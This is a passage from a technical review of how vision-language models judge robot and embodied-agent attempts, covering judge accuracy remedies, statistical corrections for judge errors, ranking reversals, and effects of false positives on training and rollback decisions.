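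The experiment tests whether a model is unusually accurate about its own work, which matters for an agent that revises its own builds. It can't rule out self-preference, because both renderings in each pair came from the same builder and no judge had to choose between its own scene and another model's.

The low scores for geometry may also understate the judges' ability. Li and colleagues compare them with a chance level of 50%, but the judges could also answer "tie" or "both bad". Those answers nearly always counted as wrong, because the computed scores treated any difference above one millionth as a real one and so almost never tied. A judge that could not distinguish two renderings would therefore lose points for saying so. When the team compared the computed scores with human choices, it treated differences below 0.05 as ties, and the scores were then compatible with people's choices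 83.7% of the time. The models may still be poor judges of geometry, but some of the pairs probably had no difference that a person could see.

To test for order effects, the team showed each judge another 36 pairs in both orders. Swapping the order changed 6 to 14 of each judge's 36 verdicts on appearance and 0 to 11 of its 36 verdicts on geometry. Those are large effects for a change that should make no difference, but the team doesn't report repeating the pairs in the same order, so some verdicts might have changed anyway. The consistency rates also don't show whether a judge favored the left or the right position.

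Results from software agents show that other effects can easily be mistaken for self-preference. In the web tests by Andrade and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Flash recognised only 47% of the failures of an agent built on the same model, compared with 63% for agents built on Gemini 2.0 Flash or GPT-4o. The Gemini 2.5 agent was the most capable of the three, so its failures may have been harder to spot. Gemini 2.0 Flash was even more lenient towards this agent than Gemini 2.5 Flash was, although the agent was built on a different model from Gemini 2.0 Flash.

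It remains an open question whether judge models favor their own work when they score embodied agents. In *VoyagerVision*, GPT-4o both wrote the building code and judged the results, but there was no second judge to compare it with, so its two false positives can't show whether it favored its own builds. A proper test would have several models build from the same instructions and then judge all the builds without knowing which model made each one, while people scored the same builds. A model would show self-preference if it rated its own builds higher than people and the other judges did, after adjusting for how generously it rated the other models' builds.

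## Changes that make judges more accurate

Two-step judging made judges of software agents less lenient, and majority votes helped judges of robots a little. Other methods change the images the judge receives, the examples in its prompt, or the model itself.

### Cropping to the decisive region

Navasardyan and colleagues added a query to direct the judge to the relevant part of the image. In this first query, a model receives the instruction and four frames from across the attempt, and draws one rectangle around the region that should show whether the robot succeeded. The model doesn't receive the outcome, so the rectangle can't encode it. Software then crops the frames from fixed cameras to the rectangle, but leaves frames from wrist cameras whole because a fixed rectangle wouldn't follow the object. In the second query, the judge receives these frames with its usual prompt and settings.

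With Gemini 3 Flash in both roles, cropping raised mean balanced accuracy from 0.773 to 0.797. On the 13 datasets that contain both outcomes, it corrected 223 wrong verdicts but made 160 correct ones wrong, a net gain of 63 from 383 changed verdicts. Chance alone would rarely produce such an uneven split ($p = 0.0015$).

The table shows the four datasets with the largest gains, the assembly dataset REASSEMBLE, and the four datasets whose scores got worse. For REFLECT, the scores are again the share of failures recognised.

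| Dataset | Full frames | Cropped | Verdicts fixed | Verdicts broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimplerEnv | 0.693 | 0.800 | 58 | 26 |
| RoboArena | 0.740 | 0.810 | 12 | 5 |
| RoboMeter | 0.850 | 0.900 | 11 | 5 |
| RH20T | 0.655 | 0.701 | 41 | 27 |
| REASSEMBLE | 0.567 | 0.591 | 12 | 9 |
| RoboMeterSim | 0.857 | 0.837 | 25 | 31 |
| BridgeData V2-Fail | 0.780 | 0.740 | 5 | 9 |
| PhAIL | 0.918 | 0.873 | 3 | 9 |
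| REFLECT | 0.567 | 0.500 | 2 | 4 |

About half of the net gain from cropping comes from SimplerEnv, a simulated dataset. On the other datasets, cropping corrected 165 wrong verdicts and made 134 correct ones wrong, a difference that could be due to chance ($p \approx 0.08$). The mean gain on those datasets is less than two points.

None of the four declines is large enough to rule out chance either, but cropping can make a judge less accurate by removing context. In half of the failures in BridgeData V2-Fail, the robot handled the wrong object. A crop around the object named in the instruction could cut out the object the robot actually moved.

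Cropping barely helped with contact-dependent assembly. The judge got three more of the 124 REASSEMBLE attempts right, and its score stayed close to guessing.

The result also depends on which model draws the rectangle. With Gemma-4-31B-it as the judge, the mean score rose from 0.768 to 0.787 when Gemini drew the rectangle, but only to 0.775 when Gemma drew its own. A badly placed rectangle can lower the score by more than a good one raises it. On UR5-Fail, Gemma's own rectangles lowered its score from 0.842 to 0.727, while Gemini's left it almost unchanged at 0.849.

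### Why a crop helps

*What Does a Zoom Actually Add?* (2026) separates several reasons why a model might answer correctly only after a zoom. The background may have interfered, the model may have failed to use a region it had already processed, or it may never have received the decisive pixels because software shrank the image first. The study tests each explanation with a different kind of second look at the region. It counts a second look as the fix only if the same operation on a random region of the same size fails. The study uses general images, not robot recordings.

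Navasardyan and colleagues ran a simpler comparison on robot recordings, with Gemini drawing the rectangles and Gemma judging. Blacking out everything outside the rectangle gave a mean of 0.784, almost the same as cropping. Enlarging the crop to the size of the original frame gave 0.774. Gemma therefore seems to benefit from the removal of distractions rather than from finer detail, but the differences are small and the comparison didn't include random crops.

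That may explain the poor result on assembly, since cropping or enlarging the image can't reveal a gap that the camera didn't record clearly. Placing the camera closer might make the gap visible.

### Showing the judge what success looks like

A judge may recognize an object but fail to identify which state counts as finished. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing VLM in Embodied RL*, tested a remedy on a simulated robot that had to turn a faucet handle. They gave the judge, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, an image from the start of the task, an image of the finished task and the image to be judged. The prompt told it to identify what had changed between the first two, then decide whether the third showed the finished state.

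The test set had 20 images. In the ten successes, the scene looked much like an expert's finished attempt. In the ten failures, the robot's arm was in nearly the same position but the handle hadn't moved. GPT-5.5 was right 42% of the time when given only the task description and the image to be judged, and 100% when it also had the two reference images.

The gain is large, but it comes from one task. Even a score of 20 out of 20 is compatible with a true accuracy as low as 83%. The 42% may be an average over several runs, since a single pass over 20 images can't produce 8.4 correct answers. The test also added both reference images at once, so it doesn't show whether the judge needed the start image.

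The gain disappeared on a second set of 20 images, in which the arm was in a different position from the one in the expert's attempt. This set also had ten successes and ten failures, with nothing blocking the view. GPT-5.5 recognised 20% of the successes and 80% of the failures, for a balanced accuracy of 0.50. It answered "not finished" for 16 of the 20 images, apparently because the arm didn't match the reference. Liu and colleagues told the judge to ignore the arm's position for most other tasks, but left that instruction out of their faucet prompts. Adding it might help.

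Their solution is to choose the image more carefully. A small network compares every frame of an attempt with frames of success, and the judge receives only the closest match. If no frame is similar enough, the attempt counts as a failure without a query to the judge. This saves queries while a robot is learning, when most attempts fail. In a benchmark, however, the same filter could fail a robot that reached the goal in an unusual way. It could also pass a robot that put a cup on a shelf and then knocked it off, because the judge would receive only the frame with the cup on the shelf.

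To produce the success image, Liu and colleagues adapted a video generator to each task with three to five expert videos, then had it generate a successful attempt from the robot's actual starting scene. A lab with a few fixed tasks could photograph the finished state instead. For an open-ended request, such as one for a nice house, a single reference image would narrow the goal to houses that look like it.

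### Training a judge on robot recordings

Further training could produce a judge that needs no extra images or queries. But the specialised detectors in *FailBench* scored lower than the models they were trained from. Chen tried to avoid this with the RoboJev judge.

More than half of the judge's 52,598 training episodes come from RBM-1M, a large collection of robot recordings. Another 10,216 are community videos that other models labelled. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol each labelled a video from four frames, and Chen kept it only if both gave the same outcome with at least 90% confidence. Chen also dropped any video that Claude Opus 5.5 had labelled differently. This filter removes many doubtful labels, but mistakes that the models share can still get through. It also leaves few unclear videos in the training data, though the judge will have to score such videos in use.

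Chen created extra failures by cutting successful videos short or pairing them with the wrong instruction. A shortened video may still show a success if the robot had already finished, so these examples carry less weight.

Training adjusted a small set of added weights in the language part of the model and left the part that processes images unchanged. For each example $x_i$ with label $y_i$, it minimised

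$$\mathcal{L}_i = w_i\,\mathrm{CE}(y_i, q(x_i)) + a(x_i)\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q_0(x_i)\,\|\,q(x_i))$$

The first term, the cross-entropy, penalises a wrong answer, with a weight $w_i$ that balances successes and failures. The second term penalises the new answer $q$ for moving away from the original model's answer $q_0$. The switch $a$ is 1 for most of the research datasets and 0 for the community videos and the SO-101 recordings. Suppose an attempt succeeded and the original model gave success a probability of 0.70. The first term alone would push the probability towards 1, but when the second term is included and $w_i = 1$, the total penalty is lowest at 0.85, halfway between the original answer and the label.

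The results differ across the three test sets. On SO-101 arms, balanced accuracy rose from 88.1% to 95.2%, with a 95% interval for the gain of 3.0 to 11.5 points. But the training data included other sessions from the same set-up, covering six of the eight tasks. On the 80 attempts at the two remaining tasks, the trained judge scored 92.5% and the original model 91.25%, a difference of one attempt.

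The trained judge did no better than the original on attempts from other labs and robots. It judged 126 of the 135 clear community videos correctly, one more than GPT-6 Astra and one fewer than Claude Opus 5.5. Chen had looked at the test sets while developing the judge, which may have slightly inflated its results.

RoboJev therefore seems to have learned mostly to judge familiar tasks on a familiar robot. It is still useful to a lab that runs thousands of such attempts. Chen estimates the computing cost at about 19 cents per 1,000 verdicts, excluding video handling, compared with about $30 for the older commercial models that Saurabh and colleagues tested.

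### Training a judge on generated videos

In *RoboJudge*, Ma, Qi and colleagues (2026) trained a judge to rate AI-generated videos of robots or human hands at work. The judge gives each video two scores from 1 to 5. Physical adherence measures whether the scene obeys physics, regardless of the instruction. Instruction alignment measures whether the right hand or gripper did the right thing to the right object.

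Of the 12,351 training videos, 831 are real demonstrations and the rest come from 14 video generators. Three commercial models drafted the scores, and people corrected them and noted the evidence. GPT-5.5 then rewrote the notes as step-by-step reasoning. Training started from Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model from 2026, and had two stages. In the first, the model learned to reproduce the reasoning and scores. In the second, it wrote its own answers and was rewarded only when its score exactly matched the human-checked one. Training took about 14 hours on four graphics processors.

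The test set has 800 other generated videos. One person rated each video, a second reviewed the rating, and an expert settled the final score. The table gives the Pearson correlation with these scores and the share of exact matches.

| Judge | Physical adherence, correlation | Exact matches | Instruction alignment, correlation | Exact matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, before training | 0.379 | 22.3% | 0.461 | 34.7% |
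| After the first stage | 0.624 | 40.5% | 0.766 | 47.1% |
| After both stages (RoboJudge-9B) | 0.645 | 43.4% | 0.775 | 51.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.489 | 33.4% | 0.733 | 48.1% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.611 | 24.5% | 0.709 | 34.1% |

Almost all of the improvement in correlation came from the first stage. The trained judge's lead over GPT-5.5 on instruction alignment is small but unlikely to be due to chance. Its lead over Gemini 3.7 Flash on physical adherence could be due to chance, because the 95% interval, −0.011 to 0.078, includes zero.

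Training also corrected the model's strong leniency. Qwen3.5-9B scored physical adherence higher than people did on 73.3% of the videos, while RoboJudge-9B scored it higher on 29.1% and lower on 27.5%. The mean squared error fell from 3.01 to 0.81. A judge that gave every video a 3 would have an error of about 1.35, a figure calculated from the published result for random scores. GPT-5.5's error was 1.36, so although it could tell better physics from worse to some extent, its scores were on average no closer to people's than a constant 3.

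Two human annotators gave the same score 52.9% of the time in their last practice round. RoboJudge-9B matched the final scores 47.3% of the time, averaged over both dimensions. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because the final scores had been reviewed, but they suggest that little room remains for more exact matches.

### Do the training gains carry over?

The 800 test videos come from different source clips than the training videos, but from ten of the 14 generators used for training, and the same group of annotators worked on both sets. Results on the test videos don't measure how the judge would do with a new generator or other raters. Ma and colleagues therefore also tried it on two outside benchmarks, which consist mostly of general videos.

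| Outside test | Before training | After the first stage | After both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| VideoPhy2, physics (correlation) | 0.179 | 0.299 | 0.346 |
| VideoPhy2, match with the text (correlation) | 0.412 | 0.552 | 0.572 |
| Physion-Eval (Youden's $J$) | 0.056 | 0.105 | 0.093 |

Balanced accuracy is $(1+J)/2$, where Youden's $J$ is recall plus specificity minus 1. On Physion-Eval, balanced accuracy rose from 0.53 to 0.55, which is still close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. The gains are clearer on VideoPhy2, though the correlation for physics remains low.

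RoboJudge-9B outperformed its starting model, Qwen3.5-9B, on outside data, unlike RoboJev and the earlier specialists. One likely reason is that Qwen3.5-9B was a poor judge and had much room to improve, whereas Chen's starting model already ranked attempts from unfamiliar robots as well as the best commercial models did. RoboJudge-9B also has not been tested on judging whether a real robot completed its task, which is the test the earlier specialists failed.

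### Rated examples and a test of equivalence

Written criteria, such as those that GPT-4o wrote for each task in *MCU*, describe a rating scale in words. Another option is to put a few examples with an expert's ratings in the prompt, which requires no training. Edwards, Tehranchi and colleagues tested this in *AI Judges in Design* on sketches of milk frothers and smartphone holders. Judging sketches isn't an embodied task, so the study is useful here mainly for its method of deciding whether a judge is as good as an expert.

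Two experts rated each of 934 milk-frother sketches from 1 to 6 on creativity, uniqueness, usefulness and drawing quality. For each criterion, the prompt described nine sketches on which the experts agreed and gave the experts' ratings, which were spread evenly over the scale. The judge then received a description and image of a new sketch. In a small pilot, 15 or 20 examples worked no better than nine, and adding images of the examples didn't help.

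The table shows how the examples affected GPT-4o's creativity ratings in the first of three runs. Each cell compares GPT-4o's ratings with the first expert's, then with the second's.

| | Average error | Average excess over the expert | Spearman correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image only | 2.04 / 1.83 | 1.88 / 1.68 | 0.11 / 0.18 |
| Nine examples, description and image | 1.40 / 1.18 | 0.56 / 0.35 | 0.10 / 0.19 |

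The examples removed most of the upward bias in the judge's scores but didn't improve its ranking of the sketches. They would therefore help more with reporting absolute quality than with finding out which of two agents builds better. Examples can also make ratings less accurate, as they did for GPT-4o, whose ratings of drawing quality were closer to the experts' without them.

Edwards and colleagues use nine tests to decide whether a judge is equivalent to an expert. The tests compare the judge with each of two experts on agreement, error, bias, ranking and the choice of the best designs. On most tests, the judge passes if its result is no more than 20% worse than the result of comparing the experts with each other.

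One of the nine tests reverses the usual logic of statistics. An ordinary test starts from the assumption that two raters are the same and looks for a difference, so a small sample can make almost any judge look fine. An equivalence test starts from the assumption that they differ by at least some margin, here one point, and requires evidence against it. In its standard form, with an average difference $\bar{d}$, a standard deviation $s$ and $n$ designs, it computes

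$$t_1 = \frac{\bar{d}+1}{s/\sqrt{n}}, \qquad t_2 = \frac{\bar{d}-1}{s/\sqrt{n}}$$

The judge passes if $t_1$ is above about 1.65 and $t_2$ is below about −1.65. In one comparison, OpenAI's 2025 reasoning model o3 rated creativity 0.57 points higher than the first expert on average. The differences (the expert's rating minus the judge's) had a standard deviation of 1.53 over about 875 sketches. This gives $t_1 = 8.3$ and $t_2 = -30$, so o3 passes easily.

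This test compares only the average of a judge's ratings with the average of the expert's. One trained novice in the study passed it against the same expert, even though the novice's ratings had a correlation of −0.05 with the expert's and so were useless for picking out creative designs. The other eight tests are meant to catch such cases.

With all nine tests, the result depended heavily on the expert and the quality being rated. On creativity, o3 passed an average of seven tests against the second expert but only four against the first. The experts agreed poorly on creativity, with a weighted kappa of 0.24, which made the tests easier to pass. A judge can therefore look "expert-level" mainly because the experts disagree. The experts agreed best on usefulness, where o3 passed fewer than four tests against either of them.

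The same procedure could test a judge that rates Minecraft houses or how smoothly a robot moves. At least two people would have to rate every attempt in the test set, so that the judge's agreement with people can be compared with people's agreement with each other.

### Cost, gain and evidence compared

The gains below are in different units, so their sizes can't be compared directly.

| Remedy | What it requires | Gain in the main test | Result on other data |
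|---|---|---|---|
| Cropping (Navasardyan and colleagues) | One extra query per attempt | Balanced accuracy from 0.773 to 0.797 | Main test already covers 14 sources; results vary |
| Reference images (Liu and colleagues) | An image of success for each task or scene | Accuracy from 42% to 100% on 20 images | Not tested beyond one simulated task |
| RoboJev (Chen) | 52,598 training episodes | Balanced accuracy from 88.1% to 95.2% | No gain on other labs and robots |
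| RoboJudge (Ma and colleagues) | 12,351 videos with human-checked scores | Correlations from 0.379 to 0.645 and from 0.461 to 0.775 | Smaller gains on general videos |
| Rated examples (Edwards and colleagues) | Nine expert ratings per quality | Average error from 2.04 to 1.40 on a six-point scale | Mixed results on a second set of sketches |

Cropping has the broadest evidence but one of the smallest gains, about the same as a vote of three judges. Reference images produced the most dramatic result, but the evidence for them is the weakest. A lab can test them on its own tasks with few resources. Training makes most sense for a lab that will keep using the same robots and tasks, or whose starting model is weak.

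Switching to a newer model may help more than any of these changes. On SO-101 arms, the strongest models of late 2026 scored about 20 points higher than Gemini 3 Flash, although they judged different attempts and saw different frames. Nobody seems to have tested whether cropping still helps those models.

A lab needs more labelled attempts to check a remedy on its own recordings when the expected gain is small. Cropping changed about 18% of verdicts, and 58% of those changes were improvements. A lab would need roughly 1,600 labelled attempts to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size. With 100 labelled attempts, it could confirm a gain like the one from reference images, but it couldn't tell whether cropping had helped or hurt.

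## How judge errors affect success rates, rankings and training

Even the best remedies leave a judge with some wrong verdicts. A lab that knows the judge's error rates can often use them to correct a success rate. Protecting a ranking, a working robot or a training run is harder, because the damage depends on which attempts the judge gets wrong.

### From the true rate to the measured rate

Suppose a policy succeeds in a share $p$ of its rollouts, and the judge has recall $r$ and specificity $s$. The judge passes a share $r$ of the successes and, by mistake, a share $1-s$ of the failures. The measured success rate $q$ is therefore

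$$q = p\,r + (1-p)(1-s) = (1-s) + (r+s-1)\,p$$

The second form is a straight line. It starts at $1-s$, because the judge passes some episodes even when a policy never succeeds, and its slope is $r+s-1$, known as Youden's $J$. The table applies the formula to the GPT-5 judge that Wu and Gao checked, with $r = 0.66$ and $s = 0.90$.

| True success rate | Measured success rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 10.0% |
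| 10% | 15.6% |
| 23% | 23% |
| 50% | 38.0% |
| 80% | 54.8% |
| 100% | 66.0% |

The judge makes weak policies look better than they are and strong ones look worse. The two kinds of error cancel where the false positives equal the false negatives, at

$$p^* = \frac{1-s}{(1-s)+(1-r)} = \frac{0.10}{0.44} = 0.23$$

A match between the judge's success rate and the human one is therefore weak evidence of a good judge, since the policy may just happen to be near this point. The bias can also change direction as policies improve. Dai and colleagues' judge overestimated the success rate of household agents that succeeded about a third of the time, but it could underestimate that of much better ones.

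The slope matters as well. With $J = 0.56$, a policy that improves by 20 points appears to improve by only 11.

### Correcting a measured rate

Solving the formula for $p$ gives

$$p = \frac{q-(1-s)}{r+s-1}$$

A measured rate of 38% becomes $(0.38-0.10)/0.56 = 50\%$, as it should. Rogan and Gladen proposed this correction in 1978, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to judges of text. They also calculate how uncertain the corrected rate is. If the judge scores $n$ rollouts, and people have labelled $m_1$ successes and $m_0$ failures to estimate $r$ and $s$, then approximately

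$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat{p}) = \frac{\dfrac{q(1-q)}{n} + (1-p)^2\,\dfrac{s(1-s)}{m_0} + p^2\,\dfrac{r(1-r)}{m_1}}{(r+s-1)^2}$$

With 1,000 judged rollouts and Wu and Gao's 50 labelled successes and 50 labelled failures, the corrected success rate of 50% has a 95% interval of about 35% to 65%. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the 100 labelled clips, so an unlimited number of judged rollouts would only narrow the margin of error from 15 points to 14.

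If a person labelled 100 of the policy's own rollouts, the margin of error would be about 10 points without a judge. At a true success rate of 50%, a lab that wanted a margin of five points would need about 385 labelled clips if people scored the policy directly, but about 770 to correct the judge's scores. The correction therefore saves labour only once a lab evaluates at least three policies, and only if the same labelled clips work for every policy. Lee and colleagues can reduce the number somewhat by labelling a small pilot set first, then collecting more clips of whichever outcome adds more uncertainty.

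The correction becomes unreliable when the judge is close to guessing. The 13 judges that Navasardyan and colleagues tested on assembly recordings had an average balanced accuracy of 0.52, so $J$ is 0.04. Dividing by 0.04 turns a one-point change in the measured rate into a 25-point change in the corrected rate. The formula can also return impossible values, such as turning a measured rate of 8% from the GPT-5 judge into −3.6%, which Lee and colleagues would report as zero.

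### How a ranking can flip

If recall and specificity are the same for two agents, the difference between their measured rates is

$$q_A - q_B = J\,(p_A - p_B)$$

If a judge has the same false-positive and false-negative rates for every agent, and is better than guessing, it will rank the agents correctly given enough rollouts. Its errors shrink the measured differences in success rate but don't reverse them, so a lenient judge can still be good enough for choosing between policies.

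The agents' ranking can change when the judge's error rates differ between agents. In a hypothetical example, the judge's recall is 0.66 for both agents, but agent B's failures look more like successes, so the judge passes more of them.

| | True rate | Specificity | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 50% | 0.95 | 35.5% |
| Agent B | 45% | 0.70 | 46.2% |

Agent A is five points better than agent B but appears almost eleven points worse. Correcting both rates with one shared specificity doesn't help. Using the average, 0.825, gives corrected rates of 37% for agent A and 59% for agent B, which roughly doubles agent B's false lead, to 22 points. Recovering the true rates requires a separate value of $s$ for each agent.

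Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found differences of this kind between language models answering exam questions. When Google's open model Gemma 4 31B judged biology answers, $J$ was 0.18 for one model's answers and 0.53 for the other's. On mathematics questions, the values were closer, at 0.64 and 0.67. In one of the biology comparisons, the shared correction gave a confidently negative difference between the models, although the true difference was positive.

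Fiedler recommends estimating $J$ separately for each model before sharing a correction. That requires labelled examples from every model, so sharing saves less labour. With a small sample, the interval for the difference in $J$ can include zero even when there is a real difference.

Judges can also be less accurate on some agents than on others. In Andrade and colleagues' web tests, the judge missed a larger share of failures by the most capable agent than by the others. A robot policy that drops objects in plain view is easier to judge than one that stops a centimetre short of its target.

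### A ranking that people reversed at the top

*WorldOlympiad 2.0* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared an automatic ranking of five embodied world models with a human one. These models predict how a scene will change as a robot acts. Each model ran on 500 cases, and ten people rated the resulting videos without knowing which model had made them.

| Model | Human score | Automatic score | Difference |
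|---|---|---|---|
| LingBot-VA | 0.608 | 0.519 | −0.089 |
| GR00T | 0.595 | 0.643 | +0.048 |
| Long-WAM | 0.512 | 0.496 | −0.016 |
| Fast-WAM | 0.487 | 0.454 | −0.033 |
| Cosmos3 | 0.435 | 0.439 | +0.004 |

The Spearman correlation between the human and automatic rankings is 0.90, but LingBot-VA is first in the human ranking and GR00T is first in the automatic one. With five systems, swapping any two neighbours gives exactly 0.90, so the correlation would be the same if the bottom two had been swapped instead. A swap at the top matters more to a researcher who wants to pick the best model.

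The automatic score comes only partly from a VLM, the small open model Qwen3-VL-8B. The weights below apply to videos long enough to be scored in several segments.

| Part of the score | Weight | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Whether objects obey physical rules | 33.3% | VLM |
| How well the scene holds together in 3D | 16.7% | VLM, from rendered views |
| How closely the camera's path matches the reference | 8.3% | Estimated camera positions |
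| How closely the object's path matches | 8.3% | Tracking in 3D |
| Ratings of the interaction | 24.0% | VLM |
| How well the frames match their captions | 2.7% | CLIP, an older image-text model |
| How closely the object's velocity matches | 6.7% | Tracking in 3D |

The VLM's ratings therefore carry about three quarters of the weight in the automatic score. Wang and colleagues attribute the reversal between the automatic and human rankings to GR00T's pauses and drifting movements, which bothered people more than they lowered the automatic score. They point to GR00T's high score for camera path, but that accounts for less than a quarter of its lead over LingBot-VA, while the VLM's physical ratings account for about half.

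The VLM did penalise the pauses. It gave GR00T the lowest rating of the five for smooth transitions between segments, but that rating makes up only 8% of the total. The disagreement with people may therefore come partly from how the ratings are weighted rather than from anything the VLM failed to detect.

The comparison is also weak because the top two models' human ratings differed by only 0.013, which could be chance. In addition, GR00T's videos show a simulator carrying out its actions, while the other four models generated their footage. The VLM may score clean simulator images more generously, which would make its error rate vary by model. GR00T and LingBot-VA also attempted different cases with different robots.

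### Errors while a robot is working

A success rate averages over many verdicts, but a robot may act on each one. *What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies* (Hu, Shridhar and colleagues, 2026) studied systems in which a VLM plans a task and gives short commands, such as "put the banana in the bowl", to a second model that moves the robot. Either a timer or a success detector can decide when a command is finished and the planner should issue the next one.

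Both were tested on a simulated two-armed robot. The detector was a VLM that also received the simulator's record of which objects were touching, to make it as accurate as possible.

| Type of task | Eight-second timer | Success detector |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 75.8% | 74.7% |
| Long, with several steps | 52.4% | 57.4% |
| Indirect instructions | 72.6% | 80.9% |

To find out how accurate the detector needs to be, Hu and colleagues then corrupted its verdicts with a probability of 10%, 30% or 50%, adding false positives in one test and false negatives in another. At 10%, neither kind of error reduced performance, which rose slightly. At higher rates, false negatives reduced success moderately, while false positives reduced it drastically, probably because the planner moved on before the previous command was finished.

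This difference arises partly because the errors were added independently at each check, so a success missed at one check had a good chance of being caught at the next. Even with a 50% false-negative rate, five checks in a row would all miss a finished command only 3% of the time. But a single false positive ends a command early, and at a 30% false-positive rate, five checks on an unfinished command would produce at least one in 83% of cases.

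Real judges' errors aren't independent, so the moderate effect of false negatives is a best case. If the arm hides the banana from the camera, the banana will probably still be hidden in the next frame, and the detector may keep missing the success. Hu and colleagues warn that the robot could then continue with a finished command for a very long time, and their tests with long timers suggest that this would hurt performance.

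### False positives as rewards

In reinforcement learning, a policy tries actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that earn a reward. If a judge supplies the reward, its false positives teach the policy to repeat failures that the judge mistakes for successes. False negatives slow learning by withholding rewards that the policy earned. *RoboReward* (2026) describes a false negative in which Google's robotics model Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 gave only two points out of five to a robot that had successfully opened a drawer.

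False positives are especially harmful early in training, when failures are common. Suppose a policy succeeds in 50 of its first 1,000 attempts. A judge that passes every success and 10% of failures would reward 145 attempts, and 95 of them, about two thirds, would be failures. A judge that rejects 10% of successes and every failure would reward 45 attempts, all of them successes.

Experiments have also found that false positives harm training more than false negatives do. *Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth State* (2019) randomly flipped correct rewards during training. Performance fell sharply as false positives increased, while false negatives did much less harm. In *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (2024), an agent with no reward for following instructions did better than agents whose instruction rewards included false positives. Both studies simulated the errors, so neither measures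 how much damage a current VLM's errors would do.

One way to reduce false positives is to raise the judge's threshold for success. The judge in *VLAW* (2026), a small open VLM, passed too many failures when its plain yes-or-no answers were used. The researchers therefore counted an attempt as a success only when the model gave "yes" a probability above 0.8, which substantially reduced false positives on 40 attempts they had labelled by hand. A stricter cutoff also discards some real successes, but this is acceptable if the robot can easily collect more attempts.

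### Keep the new policy or roll it back

Some robots improve by repeatedly attempting tasks and training on the attempts that a judge labels successful. After each round of training, the system either keeps the new version of the policy or rolls back to the old one. Often the same judge labels the training data and assesses whether the training worked.

In *Keep or Roll Back?* (Huang, Wan and colleagues, 2026), the loop's own judge still selects the training data, but a second, "sealed" judge decides which version of the policy to keep. The training process can't access the sealed judge or its test conditions, so it can't adapt the policy to them. The new and previous versions attempt the same tasks from the same starting conditions, and after each pair of attempts, a statistical test updates an interval for the difference in success. The system keeps the new version if the whole interval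 is above zero and rolls it back if the interval is below zero or the test reaches its limit undecided. This limits the chance of keeping a version that is no better to 5% per decision.

The difference between the gain that the loop reports and the gain that the sealed judge measures has two parts:

$$\text{reported gain} - \text{sealed gain} = \text{judge error} + \text{transfer gap}$$

Judge error is the reported gain minus the true gain on the loop's own test data. The transfer gap is the part of that true gain that doesn't carry over to new conditions. A better judge can reduce judge error but not the transfer gap.

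A simulated robot arm had to put groceries in a basket. The loop's judge was a small classifier that used the final images and was retrained each round on its own labels. The sealed judge was the simulator's success check, run on new starting conditions.

Over 45 rounds, the classifier kept 13 new versions, one of which was worse than its predecessor, and rolled back three real improvements. When the simulator's check made the decisions from the same number of attempts, it kept no worse version and rolled back one improvement. The classifier's mistakes did limited damage overall. The final policies in its runs gained 21 points on average, compared with 18 in the runs that the sealed judge decided. But from unfamiliar starting positions, the gains were only 2 and 6 points, respectively.

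In one round, the classifier marked 65 of the new policy's 196 failures as successes. The arm had stopped with the can still in its gripper at the edge of the basket, and the final images differed from those of a success by only a few pixels. A copy of the classifier from before the loop also passed the two such failures that Huang and colleagues show, so the flaw existed before retraining and the new policy's behavior exposed it.

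Huang and colleagues then had four general-purpose VLMs and a specialised robot judge score the recordings. The last column counts the rounds in which a test based on each judge's verdicts led to the same decision as the simulator's check.

| Judge | Of the 196 failures, share passed | Same decision, of 38 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Loop's classifier | 33% | 35 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 69% | 27 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 23% | 24 |
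| Qwen3-VL-8B | 34% | 27 |
| RoboReward-8B | 42% | 24 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 3% | 26 |

Qwen3-VL-32B was the hardest to fool but still matched fewer decisions than the classifier did. Across all recordings, it recognised only 69% of successes, while the classifier recognised nearly all. Its $J$ was 0.61, compared with 0.89 for the classifier, so real differences between policies looked smaller and a test would need roughly twice as many attempts to detect them.

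The VLMs had one advantage over the retrained classifier. After a round with no failures to learn from, the classifier marked all 36 of the next policy's failures as successes, while the other judges made no such errors.

In three further runs, Qwen2.5-VL-3B replaced the classifier in both of its roles. It kept three of 15 new versions, none of them worse, but rolled back two real improvements. One of these had raised the success rate by about 12 points. The simulator's check confirmed this after 26 pairs of attempts, while the VLM's test was still inconclusive after 300. The VLM's weakness slowed progress but did no other harm, because an inconclusive test always led to a rollback. The study didn't include any of the strongest models of late 2026, which might make fewer of these errors.

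The second loop trained a driving model on recordings from Las Vegas, Pittsburgh and Singapore, and the sealed judge tested it on recordings from Boston. The loop's own judge was a network that predicted a rule-based driving score from 0 to 1. The loop kept three new versions of the model, and all three did worse on the Boston recordings than the versions they replaced.

In runs that started from an already well-trained model, new versions scored about 0.05 higher on the loop's test images but about 0.09 lower in Boston. Better judging would not have been enough to prevent this loss, because even a perfect judge of the loop's own images would have kept eight of these 15 versions. Most of the loss also appeared on unfamiliar recordings from the three training cities, so the change of city explains only part of it.

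The sealed test could still detect real improvements. When Huang and colleagues also tried it on 76 pairs of driving models whose true difference was known, it confirmed all but one of the 12 real improvements and accepted none of the 59 changes for the worse. In a loop designed to produce real improvement, it accepted all 11 first-step gains, while the loop's own judge accepted one.

Huang and colleagues compared two versions of a published driving model on a real, full-sized van, without telling the safety driver which one was running. The version that scored higher in simulation got farther around a left-hand bend in all six pairs of drives, by 10.4 metres on average, but neither completed the bend.

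In both simulated loops, the sealed judge used exact scores, which usually aren't available on a physical robot. A lab could use a VLM as the sealed judge instead, and training couldn't adapt to it directly. But the 5% limit would then apply to improvements in the VLM's score. If the new policy's failures looked more like successes than the old policy's did, the test could confirm an improvement that didn't exist.

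### Why a check may not carry over to new recordings

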